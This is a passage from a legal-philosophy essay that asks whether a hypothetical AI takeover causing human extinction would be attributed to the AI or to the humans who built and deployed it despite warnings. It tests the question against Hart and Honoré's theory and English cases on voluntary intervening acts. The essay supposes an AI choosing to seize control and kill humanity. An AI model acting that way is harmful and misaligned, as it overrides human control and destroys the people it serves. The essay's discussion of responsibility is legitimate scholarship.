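# Does an AI's own choice break the chain of causation from humanity to its extinction?

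## The question and the ideas it needs

An AI takeover is an event in which AI systems gain decisive control over the world against human wishes. The worst version ends in human extinction. For example, people might build and train an AI, then deploy it despite warnings that it may turn against them. The AI might then choose to seize control, and humanity would die out.

People could say that humanity brought that ending on itself, since humans made the AI, knew the danger and went ahead. They could also say that the AI did it, since it chose to kill and no human wanted it to. Some people think that self-inflicted extinction would be worse than a natural one, such as an asteroid impact. Whether they should count an AI takeover as the worse kind depends on whether humanity would have caused it.

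Lawyers have long argued about similar causal chains in which an arsonist or a thief, rather than an AI, makes the later choice. The best-known theory comes from *Causation in the Law* (1959, second edition 1985), by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart and the lawyer Tony Honoré. They held that a person's free, deliberate and informed act usually breaks the causal link between an earlier wrongdoer and the harm.

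### Too many causes

A but-for cause of a harm is anything without which the harm would not have happened. In *Causation in (Criminal) Law*, Simester (2017) discusses a son who poisoned his mother's milk. She drank it, but an unrelated heart attack killed her before the poison could take effect. She would have died even without the poison, so the son did not kill her.

In the takeover chain, the builders and the AI both pass the but-for test, but so do many other people and things, including the engineers' grandparents and whoever taught the engineers algebra. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* lists some probable but-for causes of the defeat of the Spanish Armada, such as the oxygen over England, the timber in Scotland and Henry VIII's obesity. If failures to act count as well, another cause is that no Martian spaceships came to help the Armada. Honoré, who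 wrote an earlier version of the entry, gave the example of a doctor who fails to prescribe an effective contraceptive, with the result that a child is born who later commits a murder. Nobody would hold the doctor responsible for the victim's death.

The but-for test can also leave out too much. Suppose that two fires, each big enough to burn down a house, reach it together. Neither was necessary, so the test absurdly implies that neither caused the damage. Hart and Honoré therefore preferred a more careful version, which asks whether the act was a necessary part of some set of conditions that together were enough for the harm. Each fire passes this test because it belongs to its own sufficient set. The refinement matters for any single AI company, which might argue that a rival would have built the same system a few months later. That argument fails for the same reason that a fire that burns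 down a house is the cause even if another fire was close behind it. Humanity as a whole can't make the argument, because if no human had built such an AI, there would have been none to take over.

### Hart and Honoré's theory

Hart and Honoré wanted to know how people choose among all these but-for causes. According to Summers (2018), in *Commonsense causation in the law*, they first tried to state the principles that ordinary people use, then went through court decisions to show that judges, who often appeal to "common sense", use the same ones. One of their examples is a fire. No fire burns without oxygen, yet people treat the oxygen as a mere condition rather than the cause. When they ask what caused a fire, they expect to hear of a short circuit, lightning, or a lit cigarette that somebody dropped.

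Lightning and short circuits qualify as causes of a fire because they are abnormal events that make the difference between the fire and things going on as usual. Voluntary human acts also qualify as causes, even when they are ordinary.

What counts as abnormal depends on the setting. In a laboratory that takes precautions to keep oxygen out, oxygen may well be the cause of a fire. It also depends on who is asking. In another of Hart and Honoré's examples, a peasant blames a famine on drought, while officials of the World Food Authority blame the government for failing to build up food reserves. Dray (1986), in *Causal Judgment in Attributive and Explanatory Contexts*, points out that their answers differ because of a value judgement. The peasant expects little of the government and so finds its failure normal, whereas the officials compare it with what governments ought to do. The same thing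 could happen with an AI takeover. Someone who regards reckless competition between AI companies as normal will identify the AI as the cause, while someone who expects better of the companies will identify their decision to deploy it.

Hart and Honoré also needed a rule for chains of several acts or abnormal events. We trace a harm back to a voluntary act or a coincidence but are reluctant to trace it further. *Causation Outside the Law* (Lipton 1992) retells two of their examples. In one, A throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken. The flames are about to go out when B deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. B caused the forest fire, not A, even if A wanted it. In the other, A knocks B to the ground, and at that moment a tree falls and kills B. A caused the bruises but not the death, because the falling tree was a coincidence.

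Lawyers are using a metaphor when they say that B "broke the chain", because A's cigarette is still a but-for cause of the forest fire. In a draft encyclopedia entry also titled *Causation in the Law*, the legal philosopher John Gardner imagines a stabbing victim who drowns when a bridge collapses under the ambulance. The attacker undeniably put the victim in that ambulance, but is not the attributive cause of the death, which is the but-for cause to which we ascribe the harm when we ask who is responsible for it. Causal responsibility means being an attributive cause.

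Hart and Honoré contrasted attributive inquiries, which assign responsibility, with explanatory ones, in which investigators do not yet know why something happened, as in the first days after a plane crash. In the takeover chain, we already know why the extinction happened, so the dispute is about attribution. Dray doubts that the two kinds of inquiry differ fundamentally. Suppose a mechanic neglected a fault and the pilot then failed to correct for it. If the pilot's error stops us from tracing the crash back to the mechanic when we assign responsibility, it should also stop us when we only want an explanation. If Dray is right, wanting to hold somebody to account is no reason to trace the extinction past the AI to its builders.

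Much depends on whether the AI's choice is only an abnormal event, like a storm, or a voluntary intervening act, meaning a later agent's free, deliberate and informed act that produces the harm. Hart and Honoré held that a hurricane does not break the chain for a person who lights a fire knowing, from a reliable forecast, that the hurricane is on its way. If the AI's choice is only an abnormal event, builders who believed the warnings would be in that person's position and would remain the cause. If it is a voluntary intervening act, their foresight is a much weaker reason to treat them as the cause, because Hart and Honoré thought that such an act could be the cause even when it was natural and probable. They made an exception where the first party had a duty to guard against that very act. But they were writing about human acts, so anyone who wants to apply their rule to an AI has to argue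 that an AI's choice is the same kind of thing.

Honoré's reason for not tracing causation back past a deliberate act does not obviously apply to AI. He thought that if we traced outcomes back through people's choices, a student's exam success would belong equally to the parents, the teachers, the doctor and whoever paid the grant. People would then lose the sense of identity that comes from having their own successes and failures. That concern is about how humans see themselves, and it would be strange to excuse the builders of a lethal AI to protect the AI's sense of identity.

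A person whose act did not cause a harm may still have occasioned it, a weaker relation that Hart and Honoré recognised. A person occasions harm by giving someone else the opportunity to do it. In one case they discuss, a defendant carelessly left a lift shaft open, and a boy who knew that the lift was not there posed as the operator and invited the plaintiff to step in. On their theory, the boy caused the injuries and the defendant at most gave him the opportunity. This suggests a middle position on the takeover, that the AI caused the extinction and the builders occasioned it.

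Lipton thinks they got the lift shaft wrong. We would blame the boy, but we might also say that leaving the shaft open was a cause, especially if he would not otherwise have found a way to do the harm. Lipton would replace much of the theory with the rule that a cause must significantly raise the likelihood of its effect. The cause must also mark a difference between what happened and a contrasting case in which the effect did not occur. Lipton supports the rule with the example of a driver who speeds for a while, slows down, and later has a collision at an intersection. Without the speeding, the driver would have reached the intersection at a different moment, but the speeding did not make an accident there more likely, and nobody would call it a cause. Lipton adds that when we judge likelihood, we take into account whatever the agent foresaw. People who deployed an AI believing that it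 might well seize power would then count as a cause of the extinction. The AI would count as one too, so "humanity did it" and "the AI did it" would both be true.

### Causing, blame and liability

Causal responsibility is different from moral responsibility, which usually means deserving blame, and from legal liability, which means having to pay or face punishment. An example that Hart and Honoré took from New York law, and that Dray repeats, shows the difference. A man in New York City carelessly lights a fire in his house, and it spreads to the house next door and then down the row. He caused the damage to all of his neighbours' houses, provided that no later act or coincidence intervened, but under the rule that applied there he is liable only for the first. He was careless only once, and many people would not blame him more because the houses happened to stand close together.

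People can also be liable for harm they did not cause. Honoré's encyclopedia entry gives the example of employers, who bear the legal risk of wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, whether or not the employers did anything to bring about the harm. A court could in principle treat an AI company the same way, without deciding whether the company or the AI caused the harm. A finding that the AI was the sole attributive cause would not clear its makers of blame either, because recklessly risking other people's lives is wrong even when nobody dies.

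### The view that the rest is policy

Many legal scholars disagree with Hart and Honoré and think the but-for question, perhaps in its refined version, is the only question of causal fact. Lawyers put the remaining questions under the heading of "proximate cause", and scholars from Leon Green in the 1920s to Richard Wright and Jane Stapleton more recently have argued that courts answer them by deciding how far liability ought to extend. The New York fire rule is good evidence for this view, because its stated justification had nothing to do with causation. According to the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the rule was justified as a way to protect railways, a developing industry that unlimited liability might ruin because sparks from trains could burn down a town. The newest American Restatement, an influential summary of the law of civil wrongs, has replaced the phrase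 "proximate cause" with "scope of liability", as Open Casebook notes.

Critics have also attacked Hart and Honoré's method, because they claimed to describe how ordinary people think but relied on their own sense of how English is used. Summers concedes this, but replies that psychologists have since run experiments whose results support both principles, though each needs refining. But showing that people reason this way does not show that courts should, and Summers does not claim that it does.

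Hart and Honoré answered the policy view by arguing that saying a person caused a harm gives a reason for holding that person responsible, which it could not do if it only restated the verdict. Simester uses *R v Hughes*, a 2013 UK Supreme Court decision, to illustrate the problem. Hughes was driving safely, but without insurance, when a car on the wrong side of the road hit him head-on and its driver died. Parliament had made it a crime to cause a death by driving while uninsured, with no need to prove fault. To spare Hughes, the court held that causing a death required some element of fault in how he controlled the car. But if judges build fault into the word "cause", they can no longer cite causation as a separate ground for convicting anyone. Gardner adds that policy and causation do not conflict, since one of the law's most durable policies is to make responsibility depend on who caused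 what.

The policy view has an odd result for extinction. Courts limit or extend liability to compensate victims, deter wrongdoers or protect an industry. A rule adopted beforehand might deter the builders of a dangerous AI, but after an extinction nobody would be left to apply it or receive compensation. Without those policies, only but-for causation remains, and the builders and the AI are both but-for causes. Someone who holds the policy view should therefore say that no further causal fact could settle whether humanity destroyed itself, and that any remaining disagreement is moral.

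## The heroin syringe: when a free choice breaks the chain

The leading English case on voluntary intervening acts is *R v Kennedy (No 2)*, which the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided in 2007. *Causing trouble* (2007), a post on a New Zealand criminal-law blog, reprints the judges' statement of the facts. On 10 September 1996 Kennedy visited the room of Marco Bosque, who lived in the same hostel. Bosque was drinking and asked for "a bit to make him sleep". Kennedy told him to take care not to go to sleep permanently, then prepared a dose of heroin and gave him a syringe ready for injection. Bosque injected himself and handed back the empty syringe, and Kennedy left. Soon afterwards Bosque appeared to stop breathing. He died from inhaling the contents of his stomach while heavily intoxicated with opiates and alcohol.

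According to the Court of Appeal's *Regina v Kennedy*, a London jury convicted Kennedy in 1997 of supplying heroin and of manslaughter, for which he received a five-year sentence. A decade later the House of Lords had to decide when someone who helps to supply a dangerous drug is guilty of manslaughter if the user freely takes it and dies. The Lords answered, "In the case of a fully informed and responsible adult, never," and quashed the manslaughter conviction.

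The prosecutors had not alleged gross negligence, so they needed a crime by Kennedy that caused the death. Supplying heroin was a crime, but the supply harmed Bosque only through his own decision to inject. Injecting heroin was not a crime in the UK, so Kennedy could not be an accomplice to it. The prosecutors therefore relied on an 1861 statute against poisoning, which covers anyone who administers a noxious thing to another person or causes that person to take it. They conceded that Kennedy had not caused Bosque to take the heroin, but argued that he had administered it by preparing the syringe and handing it over for immediate use. The Court of Appeal had accepted a similar argument, reasoning that a jury could see the handover and the injection as a single transaction.

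The Lords disagreed. They held that either one person administers a drug or the other takes it, and that ordinarily it cannot be both. Bosque "had a choice whether to inject himself or not", and he knew what he was doing. They also overruled *R v Rogers*, in which the Court of Appeal had upheld the conviction of a man who held a belt tight around a user's arm during the injection.

Lord Bingham, who gave the reasons, began by assuming that people have free will and that "informed adults of sound mind" can decide for themselves how to act. He quoted the criminal law scholar Glanville Williams, who wrote that I may urge you to do something, and make it much more likely that you will, but I do not cause you to do it in the way that I cause a kettle to boil by putting it on the stove. Bingham also quoted Hart and Honoré, who wrote that the "free, deliberate, and informed intervention of a second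 person" normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility if the second intends to exploit the situation and the two are not acting in concert.

The Lords had already approved that sentence in *Regina v. Latif* (1996), a smuggling case in which a British customs officer carried the traffickers' drugs into the country. The officer knew what was in the packages and acted for his own purposes, so the traffickers had not caused the import. They lost their appeals anyway, because the offence also covered attempts.

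Kennedy, too, was still guilty of supplying heroin. That conviction did not depend on who caused the death, and the Lords left it alone. They held that Kennedy was not the attributive cause of what Bosque did with the heroin, not that giving it to a man who had been drinking was harmless or excusable.

### Free, deliberate and informed

Each of the three adjectives in Hart and Honoré's formula sets a separate requirement. In their forest-fire example, B's decision to pour petrol on A's cigarette meets all three, and small changes to the story show what each one excludes.

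An act is free when nothing forces the agent into it. If someone had threatened to shoot B unless B poured the petrol, the act would not be free. Necessity also makes an act unfree, as when a person can escape a danger only by harming someone else. So does duty, which is why a police officer's or doctor's response to an emergency does not usually relieve the person who created the emergency of responsibility. Williams added any other "pressure or stress" that results from the first party's conduct. Persuasion does not make an act unfree, so B's act would still be free if A had spent an hour arguing for burning down the forest.

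An act is deliberate when the agent means to do it and to exploit the situation. If B had tripped and spilled the petrol, the spill would be an accident, not a voluntary intervening act, though it might still break the chain as a coincidence. Reflexes and sleepwalking are not deliberate either.

An informed agent knows the facts that determine what they are doing. If B had believed the can held water, B would not have been informed. Lord Bingham listed deception and mistake among the exceptions to the general rule, and a dealer who passed off poison as heroin could not rely on the customer's choice to inject it.

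The English courts have recently had to decide how much a person must know to count as informed. Peter Farquhar, a retired teacher, believed he was in a loving relationship with Benjamin Field and changed his will in Field's favour. Field secretly drugged him for months and tried to make him think he was losing his mind. Farquhar died in October 2015, aged 69, probably from a combination of whisky and a sedative prescribed for him. According to the Court of Appeal's *R v. Benjamin Field* (2026), the trial judge told the jurors that if Field gave Farquhar the drink intending to kill him, they could treat this as a cause of death even if Farquhar agreed to drink it, unless Farquhar knew that Field meant the drink to kill him. The jury convicted Field of murder in 2019.

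The Court of Appeal at first upheld the conviction. It compared Farquhar to a weak swimmer who goes out to sea because a false friend has promised to help if anything goes wrong. The legal scholar Antje du Bois-Pedain (2021), in *Novus Actus and Beyond*, objected that the friend's lie makes the swim more dangerous, whereas Field's secret intention did not change the whisky. Farquhar knew what he was drinking and how strong it was.

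Later judges agreed that the direction was wrong. In April 2026 a different panel of the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction and ordered a retrial, and in December the Supreme Court unanimously dismissed the Crown's appeal. According to Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court dismisses Crown appeal over causation in Benjamin Field murder case*, the justices held that *Kennedy* remains good law and that a supplier's secret wish to kill does not by itself make the drinker's decision uninformed. So a person must understand the drink or drug to make an informed decision, but need not know the provider's motives.

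### Moore's seven conditions

Michael Moore, the legal philosopher who wrote the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, divides the formula into seven conditions. A later person's act must meet all of them before courts in the English-speaking world will treat it as breaking the chain. The last condition is that the person must be a responsible agent, with enough understanding and self-control to be held to account. Bosque's injection easily meets most of the seven conditions.

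| Moore's condition | Bosque's injection |
|---|---|
| The act comes after the first party's act. | Yes. Kennedy had already handed over the syringe. |
| The act is causally significant. | Yes. It put the heroin into Bosque's body. |
| The first party did not supply the motive. | Yes. Bosque asked for the heroin because he wanted to sleep. |
| The later agent is highly culpable: usually intending the harm, sometimes reckless, but never merely negligent. | Doubtful. Bosque meant to inject but did not mean to die. |
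| The agent wills the movement, so it is not a reflex or a product of sleep or hypnosis. | Yes. |
| No threat, natural necessity or legal duty coerces the agent. | Yes, unless an addiction counts as coercion. |
| The agent is responsible, meaning not very young, insane or very drunk. | Probably. Bosque had been drinking, but nobody argued that he was unfit to choose. |

The fourth condition fits an arsonist or a thief much better than it fits Bosque, who committed no crime by injecting himself and endangered nobody else. The Lords relied on his informed choice about what to put into his own body. They did not consider how badly he had behaved, though one could call him reckless with his own life, since Kennedy had warned him. The case is therefore better evidence that courts respect people's decisions about themselves than that a later agent who harms other people takes over the causal responsibility.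 *Latif* is closer to that second situation, and to an AI takeover, because the customs officer was not a victim.

The Lords also seem to have gone further than Moore's first condition allows. Moore says that the later agent must act after the defendant, since otherwise the two cause the harm together. In *Rogers* the defendant was still holding the belt while the user injected, so the two seem to have acted at once. The Lords nevertheless held that the user's free decision broke the chain.

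### Why an adult's choice counts as the adult's own

Williams called the idea behind these rules the autonomy doctrine. It holds that only the last person to act autonomously, along with any accomplices, is responsible for the result. Du Bois-Pedain points out that Williams did not offer this as a scientific theory. He accepted that researchers can study human behaviour as the effect of earlier causes, and he thought judges could properly consider those causes in sentencing. But he thought that when we decide whose act something was, we should treat a sane, informed adult under no pressure as the source of their own conduct. Otherwise we would treat what Bosque did as only the effect of earlier causes, as we do with the kettle.

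Some philosophers have given the doctrine a stronger basis. They argue that if B's will controls what B does, then A's will does not control it, so an action that is fully B's own cannot also be A's doing.

Williams also argued from the law on accomplices, and Lord Bingham adopted the argument. Criminal law distinguishes principals, who cause a crime, from accomplices, who encourage or help them. Suppose a woman talks her brother into a murder. If her persuasion caused the death, she would be a murderer in her own right, and lawyers would not need a separate category of accomplices. Williams argued that they developed that category because they did not regard instigators as causing the crime.

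Du Bois-Pedain thinks the rules on accomplices can have a different purpose. An instigator may well be a cause of the crime, in which case the rules adjust and sometimes limit a responsibility that already exists. That reply seems fair, because Williams's argument shows how lawyers have thought about instigators, but lawyers could have had good reasons for a separate category even if instigators do cause crimes.

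The accomplice rules also explain why Kennedy's liability depended on which country he was in, even if the syringe and the choice were the same. *Causing trouble* notes that most other countries make it an offence to use a controlled drug. In such a country, Kennedy would have been guilty of assisting that offence, and his assistance could have served as the unlawful act that this kind of manslaughter requires.

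### Cases that fit the formula badly

Du Bois-Pedain thinks the formula has never fitted the decided cases well, beginning with *Kennedy* itself. She describes Bosque as an addict craving his next fix, and says philosophers treat such a person as a paradigm of unfree action because he cannot resist what he wants. The facts on which the Lords relied do not quite support her description. Bosque was drinking and wanted to sleep, but nothing in those facts identifies him as an addict. Still, the Lords gave their answer for every "fully informed and responsible adult", and many people who die of heroin are addicted to it. In *Field*, the Court of Appeal allowed that an addiction might make a person less able to make a free and informed decision, but set the point aside because Farquhar was not an alcoholic. Courts may one day have to decide whether an addict's injection is free enough for *Kennedy*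 to apply.

In two older cases the victims reacted to an attack. In *R v Roberts* a woman jumped out of a moving car to escape a man's advances. The court held that he had caused her injuries, but that a victim's reaction could break the chain if it was "daft" enough to be unforeseeable. In *R v Blaue* a woman who had been stabbed refused a blood transfusion on religious grounds, knowing that she would die without it. The court still held that her attacker had caused her death. Du Bois-Pedain finds this pattern odd. If a choice breaks the chain because it is free, deliberate and informed, a considered religious decision should break it more easily than a daft, panicked leap.

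*R v Pagett* (1983) is a harder case because the later act came from someone other than the victim. A gunman fired at police officers while using a hostage as a shield. The officers fired back and killed the hostage, and the court held that the gunman had caused her death. Du Bois-Pedain does not see how the fatal shot can be called unfree, accidental or uninformed when it was voluntary and blameworthy enough to support a civil claim for negligence. She makes the same complaint about cases where victims of violence die after careless medical treatment. Courts often hold that the attacker caused the death, even though the doctor's error was the more immediate cause and may itself be an offence.

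Her most detailed example is *R v Wallace*. Wallace poured acid over a former lover as he slept, because she wanted to disfigure him so badly that nobody else would want him. Doctors kept him in an induced coma for six months. He woke in constant pain, with growing disability and wounds too deep to heal. For some time he hoped to improve. When doctors ruled that out, he moved to a hospital in Belgium, his home country, and asked for euthanasia, which is legal there under certain conditions. Belgian doctors confirmed that he was of sound mind and that his request was voluntary and well considered, then gave him a lethal injection.

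Prosecutors charged Wallace with murder. Her lawyers argued that both the victim's decision and the doctors' act had broken the chain, and the trial judge ruled that she had no case to answer. The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling. It compared the death to a suicide and said the jury should decide whether it was reasonably foreseeable, at the time of the attack, that the victim would kill himself because of his injuries. The judges seem to have expected the jury to say yes, but it acquitted Wallace of murder and convicted her of a lesser offence. She received a life sentence with a minimum term of 12 years.

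If "free" means only that nobody made the victim ask for death, his request fits the formula about as well as any human decision could. He had months to think about it, and doctors had tested his competence. Yet many people would find it strange to say that Wallace's acid did not cause his death.

### Feinberg's alternative

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed a different test in an early discussion of Hart and Honoré's work. He saw nothing mysterious in one person causing another's voluntary act, and compared it to pulling a trigger. If a trivial remark is enough to set a person off, that person's own character explains most of the act, and the act belongs to him or her. If it takes an enormous stimulus to make someone do what he or she would otherwise almost certainly have resisted, the act also belongs to the person who supplied the stimulus.

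Feinberg drew a general principle from this: the more "expectable" a person's conduct is, even when fully voluntary, the weaker the case for saying that it breaks the chain. He did not define "expectable", but du Bois-Pedain finds two meanings in his examples. A reaction can be expectable because it is the sort of thing people do or, however unusual it is, because the first party knew something special about the person who reacted. Both expectability and the strength of the stimulus come in degrees, so Feinberg's test gives reasons for and against a causal link, while Hart and Honoré's gives a yes or a no.

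Du Bois-Pedain uses it to argue that Wallace did cause her victim's death. The stimulus could hardly have been stronger. The victim had been willing to go through more painful treatment for a little mobility, and he gave up only when his life was beyond repair. The decision to die was therefore at least as much Wallace's as his.

Du Bois-Pedain compares the Belgian doctors to a doctor who performs an abortion for a woman made pregnant by rape. That doctor may be free to refuse for reasons of conscience, but nobody doubts that the rapist is causally responsible for the abortion. In both cases the doctor provides a lawful medical service in response to what the attacker has done, and we want doctors to be as deliberate and informed as possible in doing so.

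She also thinks the test explains why the first jury was right to blame Field, whether or not Farquhar was mistaken about the whisky. Field had spent months undermining Farquhar's confidence in his own mind and giving him reasons to drink, so Farquhar's drinking on the last night reflected his own tastes much less than an ordinary drinker's would. She argues that even if Farquhar had needed little encouragement, a person who knowingly exploits someone's weakness cannot escape responsibility by pointing out how easy it was.

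Field's intention matters to du Bois-Pedain for another reason. Lawyers have a saying that intended consequences are never too remote, and she tries to justify it. People who could not have foreseen a bad result had no reason to avoid the conduct that led to it, so it would be unfair to hold them responsible. Someone who is trying to cause that result already has every reason to stop, however unlikely success may be. Her critics give the example of a man who hopes to inherit from his uncle and suggests a cruise, hoping the ship will sink, and it does. She replies that we cannot realistically see a holiday suggestion as part of a project to kill somebody. But the man does want his uncle to die and does act on that wish. The problem seems to be that his suggestion barely raises the chance of the death, which suggests that intention alone is not enough to make someone responsible for a result.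 The point about intention would not help much with an AI takeover anyway, since the AI's builders would not be trying to cause extinction. Any case against them would have to rest on what they expected and on how far they had made the AI act as it did.

Du Bois-Pedain regards all of this as evaluation. On her account, lawyers first explain how the harm happened and then judge whether the defendant is responsible for it. The Supreme Court of Canada has drawn a similar line in civil negligence cases. *The dustbin of history?* (Plaxton, 2026) reports that in October the judges unanimously rejected the term "legal causation" as confusing. Three of them wrote that only factual causation is strictly a causal question, and that anything further is a "normative inquiry" into how far liability should reach. But less than two months later, the British justices reaffirmed *Kennedy*, and with it the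 idea that a free choice can break a chain of causation.

### What Hart and Honoré's defenders can answer

The formula fits *Pagett* better than du Bois-Pedain allows, at least as Moore spells it out. On his account, an act does not break the chain if it is merely negligent or if necessity or legal duty compels it. Both are true when a police officer who comes under fire shoots back and carelessly hits the hostage. The officer may still owe damages to her family, since negligence is enough for that. The officer can have enough control to be careless without being free enough to relieve the gunman of responsibility for her death. The same reasoning applies to the doctor who bungles the treatment of a stab wound.

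*Blaue* needs a different explanation. The woman who refused the transfusion added nothing to her injury, and she died of the wound her attacker gave her. Courts have long held attackers responsible when a victim dies because of an unusually thin skull or another hidden weakness. A defender of Hart and Honoré can treat the woman's faith like a thin skull, as a fact about her that existed before the attack.

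The formula can also handle *Wallace*. Williams's own version of the autonomy doctrine requires that the later actor not be under pressure or stress resulting from the defendant's conduct, and a man in unbearable pain from Wallace's acid plainly was. The attack also supplied his motive, so his choice fails Moore's third condition. The doctors are a harder case, because nobody had hurt or threatened them. Simester and Sullivan stressed that the doctor who gave the injection had no obligation to do so and acted calmly and deliberately. The best reply is that the doctors were carrying out the patient's decision, so the answer still depends on whether that decision was free. For this reason, Du Bois-Pedain thinks the Court of Appeal was right to treat the death as a suicide.

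These answers narrow the meaning of "free" to exclude acts done under threat, out of duty, in self-defence or in severe pain. The German legal scholar Stuckenberg complains that the concept of voluntariness is "easily stretched too far". If judges called an act unfree whenever they wanted to hold the first party responsible, the formula would explain nothing, so its defenders have to say in advance which pressures count. A workable list would be threats, necessity, duty and any serious pressure that the first party created. With that list, the chain stays intact in *Pagett* and *Wallace* and breaks in *Kennedy* and *Latif*, which is what most people would want. The formula does not explain why the jury acquitted Wallace of murder, but neither does Feinberg's principle.

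Feinberg's principle is hard to apply to *Kennedy*. Bosque asked for heroin, Kennedy handed him a loaded syringe, and Bosque used it on the spot. Hardly any human act is more expectable, which is a reason to hold Kennedy responsible. But if expectability were enough to keep the chain intact, every dealer whose customer died from the drugs would have caused the death. Kennedy also put no pressure on Bosque, so the strength of the stimulus is a reason to let Kennedy off. The principle gives a jury no way to weigh these two reasons.

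A more basic objection is also available, which is that our choices remain ours even when other people can predict them. If a woman known for her honesty finds a wallet and returns it, she does what her friends expected, and she still deserves the credit. Hart and Honoré could say the same about bad acts.

The two approaches would treat a foreseen takeover differently. On Feinberg's principle, builders who believed the warnings would remain a cause largely because they expected the AI to do what it did, and whether its choice was free would matter less. On Hart and Honoré's, the freedom of that choice would be crucial, and the builders would not remain a cause just because they expected it. Kennedy foresaw the danger to Bosque and warned him about dying in his sleep moments before handing him the syringe. The Lords still held that Kennedy did not cause the death. But he was not Bosque's doctor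 or guardian, and the answer can change when the first party had a duty to prevent the later act.

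## The unlocked house: when the later wrong was the risk to guard against

In the 1940s a decorator called Stansbie, who was working alone in a client's house, went out to buy wallpaper and left the front door closed but unlocked. According to LawTeacher's *Stansbie v Troman* (2018), a summary for law students, a thief walked in during the two hours he was away and stole several valuable things, including a diamond bracelet. The thief's act was free, deliberate and informed, and the decorator had no part in it. In 1948 the English Court of Appeal still made the decorator pay for the loss, although by the reasoning that later cleared Kennedy, the thief alone should have been responsible.

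Stansbie argued that he had no duty to protect the house against thieves. He also had a strong precedent. In *Weld-Blundell v Stephens* (1920), a case about an accountant's carelessness with a client's libellous letter, Lord Sumner had said that a person at fault is not generally responsible for an injury that a stranger deliberately chooses to inflict. The first person may have "given the occasion" for the mischief, but the stranger is "a new and independent cause". In *Stansbie v Troman*, Lord Justice Tucker replied that Sumner could not have meant such a general statement to cover facts like these. His reason, quoted in a Canadian judgment extracted on the legal research site Alexi, was that Stansbie's negligence was his failure to guard against "the very thing that in fact happened". Stansbie had to leave the house reasonably secure because otherwise thieves might get in.

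This is the very-risk exception, and it has three parts. A later agent's act, however free, does not relieve the first party if:

1. the first party had a duty to guard against acts of that kind;
2. the first party breached the duty; and
3. an act of that kind then did the harm.

A passer-by who saw the door ajar and walked on would not meet the first condition. A decorator who locked up properly would not meet the second, even if a burglar then picked the lock. The third is easier to overlook. If a neighbour had come in through the unlocked door to return a ladder and fallen down the stairs, the third condition would not be met. Locking the door would have prevented the fall, but people don't lock doors for that purpose.

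The argument for the exception is that some duties would be pointless without it. People lock doors because other people choose to steal. If a thief's free choice always broke the chain of causation, the decorator would have a duty to lock up but would never have to pay for a theft that followed when he didn't.

### Escaped trainees and a death in custody

In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co Ltd* (1970), the House of Lords considered an alleged failure to supervise people, rather than to lock a door as in the decorator's case. In September 1962, three officers had taken trainees from a borstal, an institution for young offenders, to an island in Poole Harbour. The case had not yet gone to trial, so the judges had to assume that the yacht owners' allegations were true. The officers had orders to keep the trainees under control but went to bed. Seven trainees escaped, took a yacht and ran it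 into another one, which they then boarded and damaged further. All seven had criminal records, and five had escaped from borstals before.

The Home Office argued that nobody is liable for the wrongs of another person of full age and capacity, unless that person is a servant or agent. Lord Reid answered that the claim was about the officers' own carelessness, which they knew would probably lead to damage of this kind. He concluded that their negligence had caused the damage.

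Lord Reid reached that conclusion by asking how probable the trainees' act was. He thought that a later human act breaks the chain unless it was at least "very likely to happen", and that a foreseeable possibility is not enough. Someone who buys a lottery ticket can foresee winning, because somebody has to win, but nobody would call the prize a natural and probable result of buying the ticket. He contrasted this with an 1889 Scottish case in which a showman had advertised that a balloon would come down at a recreation ground. It landed in a nearby field, and the crowd rushed in, broke the fences and trampled the crops. Everyone in the crowd chose to enter the field, but the showman could hardly have expected anything else, and the court let the claim against him go ahead.

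Lord Reid also remarked that an adult's act breaks the chain more easily than a child's. That left some doubt about whether judges would treat a sane adult's considered decision as breaking it. The question arose after Martin Lynch, a prisoner at Kentish Town police station in London, tried to kill himself in March 1990 and died nine days later. Casemine's *Reeves v. Commissioner Of Police For Metropolis*, a summary of the case at an earlier stage, reports that a police surgeon examined Lynch on the day of the attempt. The surgeon found no mental disturbance but judged him a suicide risk and advised the officers to watch him. The officers left open a hatch in the cell door that they should have closed, which gave him the means.

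Lynch's estate sued the police, who argued that his own decision had broken the chain. That would usually be a very good argument, because people are generally entitled to do what they like with their own lives, and so others rarely have a duty to protect a sane adult from a deliberate choice. But the police accepted that they had a duty to protect Lynch. In *Reeves v Metropolitan Police Commissioner*, which reached the House of Lords in 1999, Lord Hoffmann said that once they had accepted this, it was "self-contradictory" to say that their breach could not be a cause of the death because Lynch had caused it himself. Lord Hobhouse dissented because he thought that a voluntary suicide should still break the chain.

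*Reeves* matters more than *Stansbie* for understanding the exception, because it shows that judges don't use it only when they doubt that the later choice was free. Some cases do depend on such doubts. In *Corr v IBC Vehicles Ltd*, a man injured at work became severely depressed and killed himself. His employer argued that its duty, unlike a jailer's, did not include preventing suicide. The House of Lords found the employer liable in 2008, but largely because the depression had impaired the man's judgement. In *Reeves*, Lynch's judgement was not impaired, but the police were still liable because they had a duty to stop him from killing himself.

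The police did not have to pay full damages, though. The Court of Appeal had awarded the full amount, reasoning that the police could not hold against Lynch the act they were supposed to prevent. But The Independent's *Wednesday Law Report* (1999) notes that the Lords found him 50 per cent responsible for his own death, which halved the damages. So a first party who falls within the exception may still share responsibility with the person who acted later.

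### Squatters, vandals and a stolen bus

In October 1973 contractors replacing a sewer for Camden council broke a water main outside Rosemary Lamb's house near Hampstead Heath. The water washed soil from the foundations, the walls cracked and the tenant moved out. Mrs Lamb, who was living in New York, had her furniture put into storage to prepare for repairs. Squatters then moved into the empty house on two occasions. The second group burned the panelling for fuel and ripped out the central heating, and the last of them stayed until 1977. The council admitted liability for the subsidence, but not for the almost £30,000 of damage the squatters did.

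In the Court of Appeal's *Lamb v Camden LBC* (1981), three judges agreed that the council was not liable for the damage squatters did to Mrs Lamb's house, but each gave a different reason. Lord Justice Oliver thought that a reasonable man digging up the road in 1973 would not have foreseen squatters in the house a year later. Lord Denning and Lord Justice Watkins accepted that squatting was reasonably foreseeable but still found for the council. Watkins had an "instinctive feeling" that the damage was too remote, which gives later judges little guidance. Denning thought that keeping squatters out was plainly Mrs Lamb's job, because the council did not occupy the house and had no right even to enter it.

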